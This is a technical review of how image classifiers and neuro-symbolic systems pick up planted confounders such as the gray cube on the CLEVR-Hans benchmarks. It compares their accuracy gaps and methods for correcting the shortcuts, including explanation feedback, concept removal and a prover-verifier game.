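*Integrated Gradients* gives more direct evidence that the predictor used the wrong entries. This method starts from a table of zeros, gradually changes it into the real one and adds up how strongly each entry affects the prediction along the way. Stammer and colleagues compared these importance scores with the entries that the true rule mentions. The average total difference was 6.6 for class 1, 4.6 for class 2 and 3.8 for class 3, so the scores were furthest from the rule in the class with the gray cube and closest in the class with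 no confounder.

### Results with seven classes

On CLEVR-Hans7, the convolutional network scored 96.1% on the validation images and 84.5% on the test images. The slot-based model scored 96.9% and 91.0%. These gaps of 11.6 and 5.9 points are much smaller than those on CLEVR-Hans3, partly because each class counts for less of the overall score. A model that requires a gray cube but is otherwise perfect would lose 12.5 points overall with seven classes and 29.2 with three.

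The accuracy for each class, in percent, is more informative:

| Class of CLEVR-Hans7 | Convolutional network | Slot-based model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (gray cube in training) | 43 | 78 |
| 2 (metal sphere in training) | 88 | 92 |
| 3 (small cyan cube in training) | 87 | 78 |
| 4 | 91 | 96 |
| 5 | 94 | 90 |
| 6 | 95 | 96 |
| 7 | 99 | 99 |

The convolutional network recognised 43% of class 1, up from 12% on CLEVR-Hans3, so it depended less on the gray cube, though still strongly. Stammer and colleagues suggest that the dependence fell because adding classes adds images in which a large gray cube appears without the cylinder. Under the same assumption as before, 1,125 images outside class 1 would contain a large gray cube, and 73% of all images with such a cube would belong to class 1, instead of 89%. They did not test this explanation, which they could have done by adding images to the other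 classes of CLEVR-Hans3.

The slot-based model did worse than the convolutional network on class 3. It may have relied on the cyan object being a small cube. Poor position estimates could also explain the result, because the rule depends on which object is in front and the slot attention extractor estimated positions poorly even on ordinary CLEVR images. The published results by class cover only the test images, so they do not show how much of the loss in accuracy was already present on the validation images.

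### When the rules are supplied

In the same year, Shindo, Dhami and Kersting (2021), in *Neuro-Symbolic Forward Reasoning*, kept the slot attention extractor but replaced the learned predictor with logical rules written by a person. Their system turns each slot's output into facts with probabilities, such as "object 1 is a cube: 0.90". For class 1, it takes every pair of objects i and j and multiplies the probabilities of the facts in the rule:

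p(i is large) × p(i is a cube) × p(j is large) × p(j is a cylinder).

It then combines the results for all pairs with a smooth maximum. If the gray cube has probabilities of 0.95 for "large" and 0.90 for "cube", and the cylinder has 0.90 for "large" and 0.95 for "cylinder", the product for that pair is 0.73. Colour is not part of the product, so a red cube with the same size and shape probabilities would give the same result.

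The system scored 98.2% on the validation images of CLEVR-Hans3 and 98.4% on the test images. Shindo and colleagues conclude that their method is robust to confounded data if the rules are available. This is expected, since the system did not learn the rules from the confounded images. The result is more useful as a measurement of the extractor. With the correct rules, the table of objects was good enough to classify about 98% of the images, including those with cubes in other colours. Stammer and colleagues had pretrained the same kind of extractor on the same CLEVR images, which suggests that most of their model's lost accuracy on the test images was due to its predictor.

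On CLEVR-Hans7, the system scored 93.6% and 92.2%. It needed extra components for "left side", "right side" and "in front of", each trained on 10,000 examples from CLEVR. Errors in these components, in the positions and in counting could have contributed to the lower accuracy, as could the overlap between classes 5 and 6.

### Learning rules with a preference for short ones

Systems that learn logical rules from the confounded images can also do well. *The Role of Foundation Models in Neuro-Symbolic Learning and Reasoning* (2024) presents NeSyGPT, in which a vision-language model called BLIP lists the objects in an image and a program called FastLAS searches for rules that explain the labels. The paper compares NeSyGPT with αILP, which also learns logical rules but uses a different perception model. The table shows both systems' accuracy in percent on the CLEVR-Hans3 test images, by the images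 used to train the perception model and the number of labelled examples available for learning the rules.

| Images for training perception | Examples for learning rules | αILP | NeSyGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70,000 from CLEVR | 250 | 95.1 | 98.5 |
| 70,000 from CLEVR | 500 | 97.5 | 98.5 |
| 9,000 from CLEVR-Hans3 | 250 | 49.9 | 86.3 |
| 9,000 from CLEVR-Hans3 | 500 | 48.1 | 86.9 |

The images used to train perception mattered far more than the number of examples for learning the rules. After training on CLEVR, BLIP described 93.4% of the test images without error, and FastLAS found the correct rules every time. After training on CLEVR-Hans3, BLIP described 41.0% without error. NeSyGPT still classified about 86% of the images correctly, partly because a rule involves only two objects, so mistakes about the others often do not matter.

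The two sets of images differ both in size and in whether they contain the confounders. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether perception got worse because there were too few images or because the model learned that large cubes beside large cylinders are gray. A test with 9,000 CLEVR images would have distinguished between the two explanations.

The training data alone cannot explain the near-perfect scores in the upper rows, because the rule with "gray" fits the training labels of class 1 as well as the intended rule does. FastLAS weighs the length of a rule against the number of examples it gets wrong. Both rules for class 1 make no errors, and the one without "gray" is shorter, so FastLAS prefers it. For CLEVR-Hans3, the researchers also lowered the penalty for errors from 10 to 1 per example, because it had more examples than their other tasks and they wanted a shorter, more general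 rule.

Preferring short rules works on CLEVR-Hans because Stammer and colleagues created each shortcut by adding a condition to the intended rule, which makes the shortcut longer. But many natural shortcuts are simpler than the intended rule. The source tag on the horse photographs in the first section is much easier to describe than a horse, so a learner that prefers short rules would probably choose the tag. High accuracy on CLEVR-Hans3 therefore shows only that a preference for short rules suits this kind of confounder. The same caution applies to the logic learner with D-OCB concepts, which scored 97.0% on the test images.

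### Classifying by comparison with stored cases

de Olim Gaul, Gould and colleagues (2025), in *Object-Centric Case-Based Reasoning via Argumentation*, use slot attention to describe the objects and then decide the class by a formal debate between stored examples. Each example is an argument for its own label. An example can attack a more general one with a different label, and the new image eliminates all examples with features it does not have.

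To classify an image with a large cube and a large cylinder, the system starts the debate with a default argument for class 1. A stored example from another class contains a large cylinder, so it attacks the default. A second stored example, from class 1, contains both a large cube and a large cylinder, so it attacks the first example and restores the default. Examples with a small sphere are ignored because the image has none. The system decides between one class and all the others, then repeats the process for the remaining classes.

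Before the debate, the system combines attributes into features such as "small metal cube" or "small sphere" and selects those that help classification. "Small sphere" leaves out the material, so it covers both metal and rubber spheres. The next table shows percent accuracy on CLEVR-Hans3 for this system and the four models that de Olim Gaul and colleagues trained for comparison.

| Model | Validation | Test | Gap |
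|---|---|---|---|
| Debate between stored cases | 75.6 | 75.1 | 0.5 |
| Earlier argumentation system (OC-NAL) | 66.9 | 68.8 | −1.9 |
| Slot attention with Set Transformer | 98.9 | 82.4 | 16.4 |
| Slot attention with feed-forward network | 55.0 | 53.0 | 2.0 |
| Convolutional network (ResNet18) | 59.0 | 48.7 | 10.3 |

The third row is a repeat of Stammer and colleagues' model, and its result is almost the same as the original, which helps confirm the gap. De Olim Gaul and colleagues take the small gaps of the two argumentation systems as a sign that argumentation leads to more general rules. That may be right, but the small gaps could have other causes. If the selected features leave out the cube's colour, the confounder is removed before the debate begins, and any other predictor given those features would benefit in the same way. Also, a system that gets a quarter of the validation images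 wrong has not learned the training correlations very well, so it has less accuracy to lose when they disappear. The Set Transformer had a much larger gap but was still more accurate on the test images.

The comparison is also less favourable to argumentation than it seems, because two of the other models were weak. The ResNet18 reached only 59% on the validation images, where Stammer and colleagues' ResNet34 reached 99.6%. The feed-forward network that takes the slots as input probably did badly because its output depends on their arbitrary order. The most accurate model in the comparison was the Set Transformer, a neural network, so these results do not support de Olim Gaul and colleagues' conclusion that high accuracy on this task seems to require symbolic reasoning unless the model is very large.

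For CLEVR-Hans7, they removed the class that depends on relative position, since their method would have needed too many features to represent it. On the test images for the remaining six classes, their system scored 62.9%, the Set Transformer scored 91.3%, and OC-NAL scored 15.8%, which is no better than guessing.

### Rule induction with a multimodal language model

A language model that accepts images can describe objects without any training on CLEVR. Peng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Abductive Logical Rule Induction*, combined one such model, Qwen-7B, with Metagol, a program that searches for logical rules. They gave the model five images at a time and proceeded in three steps:

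1. Qwen-7B lists facts about the objects and suggests rules that might explain the labels.
2. The system strips the suggested rules of their content and keeps only their form, such as "an object with property P and an object with property Q".
3. Metagol searches for properties that fit this form and the listed facts. If it finds no consistent rule, the system asks Qwen-7B about individual facts again.

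The second step is necessary because the model's suggestions were nearly always wrong. In tasks with three relevant facts, Qwen-7B missed some of them in 50% of cases, added irrelevant ones in 86% and got some wrong in 28%. At least 98% of its proposed rules contained errors, but their form was often usable.

Peng and colleagues split 300 training images per class into 60 groups of five. Each group could produce one rule, and the most frequent became the rule for the class. Qwen-7B classified each test image by comparing it with the three rules. Their comparison on CLEVR-Hans3, in percent, includes NEUMANN, which also learns logic programs from slot attention's output.

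| Method | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-7B, direct answer | 54.8 | 51.6 |
| Qwen-7B, step-by-step reasoning without Metagol | 34.4 | 35.9 |
| Qwen-7B with Metagol | 88.4 | 81.9 |
| NEUMANN without pretrained perception | 67.4 | 68.2 |
| NEUMANN with perception pretrained on CLEVR | 96.7 | 97.4 |

Using a search program made a large difference to accuracy, and so did the choice of program. With Popper instead of Metagol, accuracy was 25.5% on the validation images and 46.7% on the test images. When Qwen-7B reasoned step by step without a search program, its accuracy fell to the level of guessing. According to Peng and colleagues, it produced long, overly detailed rules that it could not apply reliably.

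Voting among 60 groups reduces the effect of random perception errors, but not of the confounder, because the cube is gray in every class 1 image in every group. It is unclear whether the final rule for class 1 required gray. If it did, applying it strictly would have limited test accuracy to about 70.8%. The system scored 81.9%, so either the rule did not require gray or Qwen-7B applied it loosely. The second possibility is plausible, because an image with a large red cube and a large cylinder still matches a rule about a large gray cube and a large cylinder better than it matches the rules for the other two classes. Peng and colleagues report that the model did not apply the rules strictly.

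Qwen-7B is small by current standards, and stronger models would probably describe the objects better. *VLM-UQBench* (2026) includes more recent models, such as Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.8 Flash, and measures how often their correct answers to questions about CLEVR scenes become wrong when the input is perturbed. The test has no planted link between an attribute and a label, so it doesn't show which rule such a model would infer from class 1 images in which every large cube is gray.

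### Why the scores are hard to compare

The systems had different starting points, which affect the result at least as much as the method does.

| System | Perception trained on | Source of the rules | Test accuracy on CLEVR-Hans3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network (Stammer and colleagues) | CLEVR-Hans3 | 9,000 labelled images | 70.3% |
| Slot attention with Set Transformer (Stammer and colleagues) | CLEVR | 9,000 labelled images | 81.7% |
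| Forward reasoning (Shindo and colleagues) | CLEVR | A person | 98.4% |
| NeSyGPT (*The Role of Foundation Models in Neuro-Symbolic Learning and Reasoning*) | General images, then CLEVR | 250 labelled images | 98.5% |
| Qwen-7B with Metagol (Peng and colleagues) | General images | 900 labelled images | 81.9% |

Pretraining on CLEVR matters most. CLEVR contains large cubes in all colours, and an extractor learns from its object lists that colour and shape are separate attributes. The convolutional network had neither these cubes nor the object lists. When researchers tested the same system with and without this pretraining, the results differed by 29 points for NEUMANN and 45 to 49 points for αILP.

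Image resolution is another difference. Stammer and colleagues reduced the images to 128 × 128 pixels. At that size, a small sphere is only a few pixels wide and its material may be hard to recognise. Larger images could make both the class 2 rule and its confounder easier to learn.

Some studies also changed the data. De Olim Gaul and colleagues left out a class of CLEVR-Hans7. Stammer and colleagues, in some experiments with the Neural Concept Binder, used the original validation images as the test set and took new validation images from the training set. All three sets then contain the same correlations, so a high score can't be used to tell whether a model relies on shortcuts. They also made a version with simpler classes, in which class 1 is just "a large, gray cube", so a model is right to use gray as part of the rule.

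### What the gap leaves open

The gap does not show which confounder a model relied on. Stammer and colleagues' slot-based model had trouble mainly with the gray cube, as its 53.0% test accuracy on class 1 shows. But its overall test accuracy was 81.7%, close to the 83.3% expected from a model that requires a metal sphere in class 2 and makes no other mistakes, so the overall score alone could suggest that it relied on the material.

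Results by class do not show whether the extractor or the predictor is at fault. Suppose an extractor trained only on confounded images learned to recognise large cubes beside large cylinders partly by their gray colour. It might then label a large red cube as a sphere, and even a predictor with the correct rule would reject that image. Accuracy on class 1 would fall just as it would if the extractor were right and the predictor required gray. Researchers can distinguish the two cases by testing the predictor on the true object list, or by changing the cube's colour from gray to red in the object table and checking whether the predicted class changes.

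A small gap between validation and test accuracy can also be misleading. Qwen-7B had a gap of −1.4 points when reasoning step by step because it was guessing on both sets. Even when accuracy is high on both, the gap measures reliance only on the correlations that Stammer and colleagues removed from the test images. If a model relied on another regularity that the image generator produces in the training, validation and test sets, its validation and test accuracy would be equally high.

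## Correcting a model that relies on the confounder

A model that requires the large cube to be gray classifies every confounded training image correctly, so further training on the same images and labels does not correct it. Correcting it requires information that the labels do not contain. A person can supply this by naming the confounder, stating the true rule, or adding images in which the correlation does not hold.

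*Explanatory interactive learning* (XIL) relies on the first two. A person looks at a prediction and its explanation, such as a score for how much each concept contributed. She corrects the label if it is wrong, and the explanation if the prediction rests on the wrong concepts. Training then continues with a loss that includes the mismatch between the model's explanations and her corrections.

### Computing which concepts mattered

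Stammer and colleagues compute the scores with integrated gradients, the method from the previous section. Let z be the table of objects, z̃ a baseline table and g the predictor's output for a class. The importance of entry j is

IGⱼ(z) = (zⱼ − z̃ⱼ) × ∫₀¹ ∂g(z̃ + α(z − z̃)) / ∂zⱼ dα.

The baseline is a table of zeros, which gradually turns into the real table as α goes from 0 to 1. The explanation keeps only the positive scores:

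êⱼ = max(IGⱼ(z), 0).

The published formula has "min" instead of "max", but this must be a misprint, since the text says that only positive importance should remain.

If an idealised predictor multiplies the entries that its rule mentions, their scores depend on which rule it uses. The intended rule for class 1 mentions four entries: "large" and "cube" in one row, and "large" and "cylinder" in another. In an image that satisfies the rule, all four equal 1, so at point α on the path each equals α. The slope with respect to one entry is the product of the other three, α³, so each entry's score is the integral of α³ from 0 to 1, which is 1/4. The narrower rule also mentions "gray", so it has five entries that score 1/5 each.

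| Entry | Score under the intended rule | Score under the narrower rule | Person's feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cube: large | 0.25 | 0.20 | 1 |
| Cube: cube | 0.25 | 0.20 | 1 |
| Cube: gray | 0 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Cylinder: large | 0.25 | 0.20 | 1 |
| Cylinder: cylinder | 0.25 | 0.20 | 1 |

Both predictors give this image an output of 1, but their explanations differ in the row for "gray".

### Adding the mismatch to the loss

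The feedback A has a 1 for every entry that should count and a 0 for every other entry. The total loss over N images is

L = L_class + λ · (1/N) Σᵢ Σⱼ (Aᵢⱼ − êᵢⱼ)²,

where L_class is the usual classification loss and λ sets the weight of the feedback. If one first rescales the scores in the example so that the largest is 1, the intended rule has a mismatch of 0 and the narrower rule a mismatch of 1. Stammer and colleagues set λ to 1,000 for CLEVR-Hans3 and to 10 for CLEVR-Hans7.

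The explanation is made of gradients, so minimising this loss requires the gradient of a gradient. Standard software discards the information needed to compute it. Stammer, Schramowski and Kersting therefore included in their published code a copy of Captum, a library of explanation methods, with one line changed so that the explanations keep their gradients.

Feedback can apply to one image, to all images of a class or to the whole dataset. The single statement "in class 1, the large cube and the large cylinder matter" covers 3,000 training images, whereas with heatmaps a person has to mark the relevant region in each image.

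A program, rather than people, supplied the feedback in the experiments. In the main experiment it supplied the complete true rule for every class, so the results show what the method can achieve with perfect feedback.

### Heatmaps and concepts compared

For the convolutional network, the feedback consisted of exact outlines of the relevant objects in every training image, and the loss compared these with the network's heatmaps. For the slot-based model, the loss compared the concept scores with the true rules. The table shows accuracy in percent.

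| Model | CLEVR-Hans3: validation | CLEVR-Hans3: test | CLEVR-Hans7: validation | CLEVR-Hans7: test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | 99.6 | 70.3 | 96.1 | 84.5 |
| With corrected heatmaps | 99.7 | 70.8 | 96.1 | 89.3 |
| Slot-based model | 98.6 | 81.7 | 96.9 | 91.0 |
| With corrected concepts | 100.0 | 91.3 | 98.8 | 95.0 |

On CLEVR-Hans3, correcting the heatmaps made almost no difference, because the outlines contained no colour information. On CLEVR-Hans7, the same correction raised test accuracy by nearly five points. Outlines can help when a network relies on the wrong objects, and this may happen more often with seven classes, some of which depend on groups of objects.

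Correcting the concepts raised the slot-based model's test accuracy on CLEVR-Hans3 by almost ten points. The feedback may not account for the whole gain, since Stammer and colleagues also trained the corrected model with ten times the original model's learning rate.

On the test images, the total difference between the concept scores and the true rules also fell, by 64% for class 1, 76% for class 2 and 82% for class 3. Training reduced this same difference through the loss, so the drop confirms that the training worked on new images but is not independent evidence that the model reasons correctly.

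On CLEVR-Hans7, the difference fell by 54% over all classes but by only 29% for classes 3 and 5. Stammer and colleagues attribute the smaller drop to the Set Transformer's weakness at counting. But classes 4 and 6 also require counting (five small objects in one, three metal cylinders in the other), and their differences fell by 73% and 62%. Something else must contribute, perhaps the relative positions in class 3 and the two variants of class 5.

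### Why a gap remains after correction

Even with the true rules as feedback, the corrected model was 8.7 points less accurate on the CLEVR-Hans3 test images than on the validation images. When Stammer and colleagues trained the predictor on the true object lists instead of the extracted tables, the corrected model was nearly perfect on the test images. Errors in the extracted tables therefore contribute to the remaining gap.

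These errors are probably not the full explanation. Shindo and colleagues' hand-written rules reached 98.4% on the same test images with a similar extractor, so a predictor that follows the right rule loses little accuracy to wrong table entries. The errors may do more damage during correction, because feedback applies only where the extracted table satisfies the rule. If the extractor mistakes the cube for a sphere, no row matches the feedback "the large cube matters". The corrected model may also still rely partly on colour, since its scores remained furthest from the true rule in class 1.

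### One rule for the whole dataset

Stating the full rule for every class requires a person who knows it. Stammer and colleagues also tested much weaker feedback, the single instruction that "gray" should never matter for any class. Here A has a 1 for each *forbidden* entry and a 0 elsewhere, and the penalty comes from a method that Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez proposed in 2017:

λ Σᵢ Σⱼ (Aᵢⱼ · ∂/∂zᵢⱼ Σₖ log ŷᵢₖ)²,

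where ŷᵢₖ is the predicted probability of class k for image i. The penalty is large when a small change in a "gray" entry would shift the predicted probabilities.

| Test accuracy on CLEVR-Hans3 | Class 1 | All classes | Classes 2 and 3, calculated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without correction | 53.0% | 81.7% | 96.1% |
| "Never use gray" | 83.5% | 83.3% | 83.1% |

The instruction raised accuracy on class 1 by 30 points but overall accuracy by less than two, because average accuracy on the other two classes fell by 13 points, which offset most of the gain. Stammer and colleagues describe the result on the full test set as "minor advantages". The last column is calculated from the other two. The classes are equally large, so overall accuracy is the average of the three, and the average for the other two classes is (3 × 81.7 − 53.0) / 2, or about 96, before the instruction and (3 × 83.3 − 83.5) /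 2, or about 83, after it.

The calculated 96.1% is plausible because it fits the appendix's 92% for class 2 if the class 3 figure was close to 100%. The drop to 83.1% has no published explanation, but at least two are possible.

One possible explanation is the other confounder. The instruction doesn't address the small sphere's material, so a predictor that can no longer use gray might rely more on metal. If accuracy on class 3 stayed at 100%, accuracy on class 2 would have fallen to about 66%, toward the 50% expected from a model that accepts only metal spheres.

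The other is the penalty itself. Let oₖ′ be the effect of a "gray" entry on the predictor's raw score for class k, before the softmax turns the scores into probabilities. With K classes, the derivative inside the penalty equals

Σₖ oₖ′ (1 − K ŷₖ).

The penalty is zero if gray affects none of the scores, as intended, but also if the model gives every class the same probability, whatever the effect of gray. Training can therefore lower the penalty by making the model less certain, and a less certain model may make more mistakes in all classes. The published results for this experiment cover only the test images. Accuracy on the validation images would help decide between the two explanations, because a shift to the metal sphere would not lower accuracy there.

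The instruction also has a loophole. Each object has exactly one of eight colours, so a predictor that does not use the "gray" entry can still recognise gray cubes by the zeros in the other seven colour entries. This could be one reason why accuracy on class 1 stopped at 83.5%. Banning all colours would close the loophole but make class 3 impossible to recognise, since its rule requires a blue and a yellow sphere. The wider ban would therefore have to apply to class 1 alone.

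### Setting a concept to zero

A penalty discourages the predictor from using the forbidden concept but leaves the concept in the table. Removing the concept is more direct. Stammer and colleagues tried this with the Neural Concept Binder, whose codes come from unlabelled images. A person inspects the codes to find the symbols that stand for gray. The system then sets those symbols to zero for every object, as if it had not detected the colour, and retrains the predictor on the edited codes.

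The experiment used one trained model and a simplified version of CLEVR-Hans3 in which each class depends on a single object. Large cubes in class 1 were always grey in the training images but could be any colour in the test images. Before correction, the model's accuracy was 99.2% on the validation images and 79.3% on the test images. If it made no mistakes in the other two classes, it classified only about 38% of the class 1 test images correctly.

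Penalising the use of gray, as in the 2021 experiments, raised test accuracy considerably, and setting the gray symbols to zero raised it further. Setting them to zero is also simpler, because it requires no second-order gradients and no weight λ to balance two goals.

The hard part is finding all the symbols for gray. In the model described earlier, C4, O13 and P6 meant gray, while H5 covered both gray and red objects. If the person misses P6, the predictor can still use it to detect gray. If she removes H5, some red objects lose part of their description. A supervised extractor avoids this problem because it has just one entry for gray per object.

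The loophole from the previous section remains, however. Deleting C4 from a gray cube's code leaves block C empty, which is as good a sign of gray as C4 was. The results suggest that the predictor did not exploit this fully, but nothing in the method prevents it. Giving each large cube a random colour in the training tables would be safer, because the edited entries would then contain no trace of the original colour. Creating these counterexamples requires changing only a few table entries, whereas image counterexamples require new pictures.

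The rule for class 2 depends on the cube's material, so removing a concept or banning it everywhere doesn't correct the model's reliance on the confounder. Feedback has to specify which object's material matters.

### A game between two provers and a verifier

All these corrections depend on someone recognising the confounder or knowing the rule. *Neural Concept Verifier* (Turan, Asadulla and colleagues, 2026) trains the predictor without feedback about concepts, by making it classify from small selections of concepts, some of which are chosen to mislead it.

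The method uses three networks. Two *provers*, called Merlin and Morgana, each receive all of an image's concepts and select a few. Merlin's selection should help the *verifier*, called Arthur, predict the correct class, and Morgana's should lead Arthur to predict a wrong one. Arthur receives only the selected concepts, without information about which prover selected them, and either outputs a class or abstains, written ⊥. Morgana can only select from the image's own concepts and cannot add new ones.

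Two rates describe how well Arthur does. If S is Merlin's selection, Ŝ is Morgana's, A is Arthur's output and y is the true class, then

completeness = P[A(S) = y],

soundness = P[A(Ŝ) ∈ {y, ⊥}].

Completeness is Arthur's accuracy with Merlin's help. Soundness is the share of images for which, despite Morgana's interference, Arthur either answers correctly or abstains.

The concepts for CLEVR-Hans come from a Neural Concept Binder pretrained on ordinary CLEVR scenes, which stays fixed. Each prover selects 12 of 64 entries. Training alternates between two steps:

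1. Merlin adjusts its selections to reduce Arthur's error L_M, and Morgana adjusts hers to increase Arthur's error L_M̂. In this step, the selections are soft weights so that gradients can pass through them.
2. Each prover keeps only its 12 entries with the largest weights, and Arthur adjusts to reduce the combined error (1 − γ) L_M + γ L_M̂.

The weight γ is 0.5 for CLEVR-Hans, so both provers count equally. L_M̂ treats abstaining as correct when Arthur scores it above the true class. After training, the system drops Morgana and classifies new images from Merlin's selections alone.

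Morgana's role in the game discourages some shortcuts, such as inferring a class from a single object. For example, an image of class 2 may contain a large gray cube. If Arthur took any large gray cube as proof of class 1, Morgana could show him only that cube, and he would misclassify the image.

The narrower rule for class 1 passes this test. It requires both a large gray cube and a large cylinder, and no training image outside class 1 contains both, so Morgana has nothing misleading to select. Without clean images, the game does not favor the intended rule over the narrower one.

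### What the guarantee says

The game comes from work on *Merlin-Arthur classifiers* by Wäldchen and colleagues (2024), who proved that low error rates imply informative selections. Turan and colleagues apply this result to each class k separately, treating classification as a choice between "class k" and "any other class".

The central quantity is the *precision* of Merlin's selections. Take an image, note the concepts Merlin selects from it, and collect all images that have the same values for those concepts. Precision is the probability that an image in this collection agrees with the first one on whether it belongs to class k, averaged over all starting images. Let ε_c be the share of class k images that Arthur fails to recognise from Merlin's selection, and ε_s the share of other images for which Morgana gets Arthur to answer k. Then

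precision ≥ 1 − ε_c − (κ/α) ε_s / (1 − ε_c + (κ/α) ε_s / B).

B is the ratio of the larger group to the smaller, which is 2 for one class against two others of the same size. The other two quantities are harder to pin down:

- κ measures how far a set of features can be concentrated in a few images of one group while being spread over many images of the other. If κ is large, Merlin can use features that are equally common in both groups and thus uninformative, and the error rates can still be low.
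- α compares Morgana's success at finding convincing evidence for the wrong class with Merlin's success at finding it for the right one. If Morgana searches badly, α is small, and high soundness means little.

In general, neither can be estimated from data. The table shows how much this matters for error rates of ε_c = 1% and ε_s = 0.1%.

| κ/α | Guaranteed precision |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 |
| 10 | 0.98 |
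| 100 | 0.89 |
| 1,000 | 0.32 |

If Morgana never succeeded, κ and α would drop out of the formula. Measured soundness did reach 100% on the version of CLEVR-Hans3 without confounders. But a finite test cannot show that the true error rate is exactly zero, and even a very small error rate weakens the guarantee if κ/α is large enough.

Turan and colleagues support a small κ by arguing that it cannot exceed the number of selected concepts. But the original limit is the number of features of the relevant kind in one image. They treat Merlin's whole selection as the feature, and there are more than three trillion ways to select 12 entries from 64. So 12 is not a safe upper limit, though κ could still be small. For α, they point out that both provers have the same kind of network and call this heuristic evidence. They do not compute the guarantee for any of their models and describe the theory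 as motivation.

Even a guaranteed precision of 1 would not rule out a shortcut, because precision depends on the images used to measure it. Among confounded images, every image with a large gray cube and a large cylinder belongs to class 1, so a selection that includes "gray" is perfectly precise. The guarantee means that Merlin's concepts predict the label in data of the same kind, but a confounder also predicts the label in that data.

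### Results with a few clean images

Turan and colleagues tested the effect on shortcuts by mixing different proportions of *clean* images, in which the confounder does not accompany the label, into the training and validation data. They compared the verifier with an ordinary linear predictor and an ordinary nonlinear predictor that use the same concepts. The table shows percent accuracy on clean test images, with the validation-test gap in brackets.

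| Clean images | Hans3: linear | Hans3: nonlinear | Hans3: verifier | Hans7: linear | Hans7: nonlinear | Hans7: verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90.5 (5.1) | 95.0 (3.7) | 94.2 (5.2) | 85.3 (5.1) | 90.7 (7.4) | 92.2 (6.2) |
| 1% (105) | 91.0 (5.3) | 94.8 (4.3) | 97.1 (2.3) | 85.4 (5.3) | 92.7 (5.5) | 94.7 (3.5) |
| 5% (525) | 93.3 (2.0) | 96.1 (2.3) | 98.9 (0.7) | 86.4 (4.0) | 95.2 (3.1) | 96.2 (2.2) |
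| 20% (2,100) | 93.5 (2.2) | 98.1 (1.1) | 98.8 (0.6) | 87.2 (2.7) | 97.0 (1.2) | 97.7 (0.9) |

With no clean images, the gap persists, as one would expect from the argument about the narrower rule. The paper's text says the verifier had the highest test accuracy in every setting, but on CLEVR-Hans3 without clean images, the ordinary nonlinear predictor had higher accuracy (95.0% to 94.2%) and a smaller gap. The difference in accuracy is smaller than the variation between training runs, so it does not show that the game does harm, but it does contradict the claim that the game helps on this dataset without clean images. On CLEVR-Hans7, the verifier was ahead by 1.5 points.

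Just 105 clean images were enough to raise the verifier's test accuracy on CLEVR-Hans3 by almost three points, while the nonlinear predictor did not improve. If those images are spread evenly over three classes and eight colours, about 31 of them show a class 1 scene whose large cube is not gray. With 525 clean images, the verifier reached 98.9%, the same as in a separate experiment with no confounders in the training data. The nonlinear predictor needed 2,100 clean images to match its own result from that experiment, 98.1%.

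It is less clear how much of this is due to the game. Arthur starts as a trained nonlinear predictor and gets another 50 passes through the data, so it is trained on the clean images many more times than the predictor it is compared with. Restricting Arthur to 12 entries could also help even without a misleading prover. Two further runs would separate these effects, one with 50 extra passes but no provers and one with Merlin alone. Turan and colleagues did train on photographs without Morgana's influence, and soundness collapsed while accuracy hardly changed, but that experiment had no planted shortcuts.

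The shortcut was also weak before any correction. The uncorrected nonlinear predictor scored 95.0% on the test images, whereas the slot-based model of 2021 scored 81.7% with the same type of predictor, a Set Transformer. If all its mistakes were in class 1, the newer model recognised about 85% of that class. One possible reason is that the Neural Concept Binder spreads gray over several symbols, some of which also cover other colours, so no single entry identifies the colour. But the simplified version of CLEVR-Hans3 produced a large gap with the same kind of codes, so this can't be the full explanation.

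### What each method has to know

The accuracies in the next table cannot be used to rank the methods because their starting points differ too much. The uncorrected predictor in Turan and colleagues' experiments was already more accurate than the corrected model of 2021. The table is more useful for comparing what each method requires a person to contribute.

| Method | What the person must know | What the person provides | Test accuracy on CLEVR-Hans3 |
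|---|---|---|---|
| Correcting heatmaps | Which objects matter | Outlines in every training image | 70.3% to 70.8% |
| Correcting concepts | The true rule | One rule per class | 81.7% to 91.3% |
| "Never use gray" | The confounder | One instruction | 81.7% to 83.3% |
| Setting gray to zero | The confounder and its symbols | A list of symbols | Improved, on a simplified version |
| Verifier | Nothing about the concepts | 525 clean images with labels | 94.2% to 98.9% |

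Correcting the concepts gave the largest gain, but it also required the most knowledge. Someone who can state the complete rule for every class could write it as a program and skip the learned predictor. Shindo and colleagues did this and got better results. Feedback on explanations is more useful when a person knows only part of the rule. For example, a doctor may be unable to define a disease by its visible features but still be certain that a ruler at the edge of the photograph has nothing to do with it.

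Naming the confounder takes less knowledge, but someone has to notice it first. The explanations help by showing that "gray" contributes to the prediction, though they cannot show that this is a mistake. Someone who saw only the training images would find a gray cube in every class 1 scene and might reasonably accept the colour as part of the rule.

Clean images work even if nobody has identified the confounder, so they are the most attractive option for unsuspected shortcuts. They are also hardest to obtain in that case, because new images from the same source will probably contain the same correlation. Researchers can make clean CLEVR images by changing a line in the generator, but only if they know which attribute to vary. Real photographs from a second hospital or a different camera may happen to break the correlation, but they may also introduce a new confounder.

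## Right answers from wrong concepts

In the correction experiments, the extractor mostly recognised "gray" correctly, but the predictor used it in a wrong rule. The reverse can also happen. If a person writes the correct rule into the predictor and the extractor learns its concepts only from the final labels, the model can predict every label correctly even though its concepts have the wrong meanings. This wrong assignment of meanings is called a *reasoning shortcut*.

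*Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with a self-driving car. Engineers give the car the rule "stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light" and train it on images labelled only with the correct action. The network can learn to activate its "red light" concept for both red lights and pedestrians and never use its "pedestrian" concept, and the car still stops whenever it should. If the rule then changes so that in an emergency the car may pass a red light when no pedestrian is on the road, the car will drive on even when there is one, because the network never detects pedestrians. Even under the original rule, the network's explanations are wrong, because it reports a red light when the image shows a pedestrian.

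### Six ways to name three colours

Suppose every image shows two objects, each gray, red or blue, and the label records only whether they have the same colour. The predictor has the correct rule, "the two colour names are equal". The extractor has to give each object one of three colour names, but no labels show which name belongs to which colour.

| Gray objects get | Red objects get | Blue objects get | Labels |
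|---|---|---|---|
| gray | red | blue | All correct |
| red | gray | blue | All correct |
| red | blue | gray | All correct |
| gray | gray | blue | Wrong for a gray and a red object |

There are 3³ = 27 ways to assign the names. Six of them give each colour a different name, so two names are equal exactly when the colours are, and every label is correct. The other 21 give at least two colours the same name, so they mislabel some pairs. Only one of the six is the intended assignment, and the other five are reasoning shortcuts. No new image can distinguish these five from the intended assignment through this label.

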